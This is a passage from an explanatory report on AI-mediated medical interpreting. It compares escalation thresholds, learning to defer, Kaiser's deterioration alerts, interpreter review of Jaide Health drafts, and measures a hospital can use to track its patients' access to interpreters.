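|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 65 | 35 | 135 |
| 95% | 500 | 90 | 10 | 410 |

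Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% adds 300 calls and catches 25 more errors, or one for every 12 calls. At 6 minutes per call, catching each one takes 72 minutes. This is worthwhile if an error does 200 minutes' worth of harm, but not if it does 50. A hospital therefore needs different thresholds for different conversations, which again requires classifying them.

At the 80% threshold, the 135 unnecessary calls, at $20 to $50 each, would cost $2,700 to $6,750. Doctors might also start cancelling the calls if two out of three were unnecessary.

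A threshold takes no account of how well the human would do. In 2018, the computer scientists Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system learns to pass on cases that the expert is likely to handle better. In the terms of the invented clinic, it should call an interpreter when

(machine's error rate − interpreter's error rate) × H > cost of the call.

Suppose the machine has a 15% chance of a serious error in each of two conversations, so a confidence threshold would treat them the same way. H is 100 and a call takes 6 minutes. In the first conversation, the available interpreter has a 5% error rate, so calling prevents 10 minutes' worth of harm and is worthwhile. In the second, the only interpreter has to work through a third language and has a 12% error rate. Calling would prevent only 3 minutes' worth of harm, so the system keeps using the machine.

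A system that learns when to call an interpreter needs records of how well both the machine and the interpreters did on similar conversations. Hospitals have few such records for rare languages. This design could also prolong poor service. If a hospital has only weak interpreters for a language, the system will learn not to call them, and the hospital may see no demand for better ones.

Both methods depend on estimates of the machine's errors, and those estimates may be wrong. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) argues that translation models aren't designed to detect when they are likely to fail. In one hypothetical case, a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest, and the machine translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure". The translation is fluent and plausible, so the doctor may not suspect a heart problem.

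Lopez Vera presents no new data, but the quality estimates for Chinese discharge instructions understated the risk of faulty translations, which supports the concern. Speech adds another difficulty, because the translation step can assign high confidence to a sentence that the software transcribed incorrectly.

### Alerts that bring staff to the bedside

Hospitals already use automatic escalation for patients who are getting worse. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated one such system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Software calculated a risk score from each ward patient's electronic record. When the score passed a threshold, a nurse working remotely reviewed the record and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team, which treats patients who suddenly deteriorate.

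Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and February 2019. The study covered 548,838 hospital stays outside intensive care, and patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of them (8%). The researchers compared the 15,487 of these stays at hospitals using the system with the 28,462 at hospitals that hadn't yet introduced it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of dying within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

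Kaiser did not randomise the hospitals, and other improvements in care over those years may explain part of the difference. The main outcome was deaths rather than expert visits. But the system was designed to bring in a nurse whom nobody on the ward had called, so automation can add expert attention as well as replace it.

Kaiser's system had two advantages over an AI interpreter. It used measurements made independently of the software, such as vital signs and lab results, whereas an AI interpreter's confidence score is a judgement about its own output. Nurses also screened Kaiser's alerts, so busy ward staff didn't receive every one directly.

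An AI interpreter could also use outside information to decide when to call a human, such as the language, the type of appointment, or the patient asking the same question twice. It could also give the patient a button to request one. On Alibaba's shopping site, a separate monitoring program started about four times as many handoffs as the workers did on their own initiative, which suggests that a second system can add many handoffs.

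Some patients prefer an app for privacy, and Section 1557 doesn't require anyone to accept an interpreter. A system that calls interpreters automatically should therefore ask the patient, in their own language, before connecting one.

### An interpreter checks every draft

A hospital can build human review of written translations into its ordinary workflow, so nobody has to decide whether to escalate. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where about 70% of patients speak Spanish, does this with software from Jaide Health, a start-up. Before the hospital adopted the software, interpreters spent up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge and could finish only about four sets a day.

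Staff now paste the English text into Jaide's website, which drafts the Spanish version. An interpreter corrects the draft before the family receives it. The work takes 5 to 10 minutes per discharge. All the hospital's interpreters use the software for written discharge instructions. Haynes reports that the time saved goes to more complex cases.

Under this design, an interpreter still reviews every document, but the time an expert spends on each discharge has fallen by more than 90%. The share of documents reviewed doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. At 250 words a minute, reading a 500-word sheet and its translation once each takes 4 minutes. An interpreter who finishes in 5 minutes has only one minute to compare the doses and correct mistakes.

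Jaide reports that more than 99% of the Spanish summaries were "medically acceptable", a figure the company calculated itself from the interpreters' feedback. Interpreters who skim the drafts will miss errors and rate those drafts as acceptable, so careless review could make the software look better. At Seattle Children's, 24% of the AI's Spanish instruction sets contained a clinically important error. That hospital used different software and a different standard, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason for an outside check in Los Angeles.

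Interpreters may also come to approve drafts without reading them. If 99% really are acceptable, an interpreter who checks 40 a day will see a bad one about every two and a half days. People who check a reliable machine tend to relax, as the testers of Claude Code did during a session. The hospital could occasionally plant an error in a draft, record whether the reviewer catches it, and correct it before the family sees the document. If reviewers caught only half of the planted errors, about 0.5% of all discharge papers would reach families with a serious mistake.

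The savings also depend on the language. Reviewing a draft as faulty as Seattle's Somali translations could take as long as translating the original from scratch, and a tired reviewer might leave more errors than a translator would make.

Human review takes the least effort when staff can reuse the text, because one careful check can cover thousands of identical reminders. GP practices in Frimley, in southern England, used AI to translate appointment reminders into six languages, and bilingual NHS staff checked the messages. The practices reported fewer missed appointments. Discharge sheets all differ, so each one needs its own check.

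For speech, the closest equivalent is a person who follows the conversation and corrects the machine as it goes. Opalite Health says its system lets staff do this. But a person who follows a single conversation could interpret it instead, so the hospital saves money only if each person monitors several at once. That person would then miss part of each conversation, and the patient might hear an error before it is corrected.

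### What a hospital should count

None of these designs will keep working if interpreters become harder to reach or reviewers stop paying attention. Haynes recommends that California's Medicaid contracts require reports on AI use, including its volume, the languages involved and any incidents. These figures would be useful, but to detect erosion, an organisation also has to measure how easily staff can reach interpreters and whether reviewers are still paying attention.

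| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Expert involvement, by language and risk | Conversations with a professional interpreter, divided by all that needed one | A fall in one language or in consent discussions |
| Waiting time for a human | Time from request to connection, including abandoned requests | Longer waits at night or for particular languages |
| Audited errors that nobody escalated | Bilingual checks of a random sample of conversations handled by the machine alone | Serious errors while the escalation rate stays low |
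| Interpreter staffing | Paid hours, vacancies and departures in each language | Fewer hours without a fall in the number of patients who need an interpreter |

Interpreter use can rise overall even when speakers of one language lose much of their access to interpreters. Suppose a hospital has 900 conversations with Spanish speakers and 100 with Somali speakers each month. Before it introduces AI, interpreters take part in 40% of the Spanish conversations and 80% of the Somali ones, or 440 in total. Afterwards they take part in 45% and 40% respectively, or 445 in total. The number of Somali conversations with an interpreter has fallen by half, from 80 to 40.

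Average waiting times can mislead in the same way, because a few common languages make up most of the calls. If doctors give up after three minutes, the average also leaves out the longest waits. Most healthcare leaders in Boostlingo's survey would switch to AI after five minutes, so a hospital could track how often waits for each language exceed five minutes.

Audits are probably the most expensive of these measures, because a hospital would need to check about 300 conversations in each language to rule out a 1% error rate. With five languages and 15 minutes per check, that comes to 375 hours of bilingual work. The hospital also has to record the conversations, which some patients may refuse, and it should protect the recordings as carefully as other medical records. It could save money by checking more of the serious conversations and fewer about appointments.

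Staffing can give an early warning of declining access to interpreters, because a hospital may cut interpreters' hours or leave posts empty before waits grow. The hospital should base staffing on the number of patients who need an interpreter rather than on last year's calls, since calls also fall when staff stop asking for interpreters.
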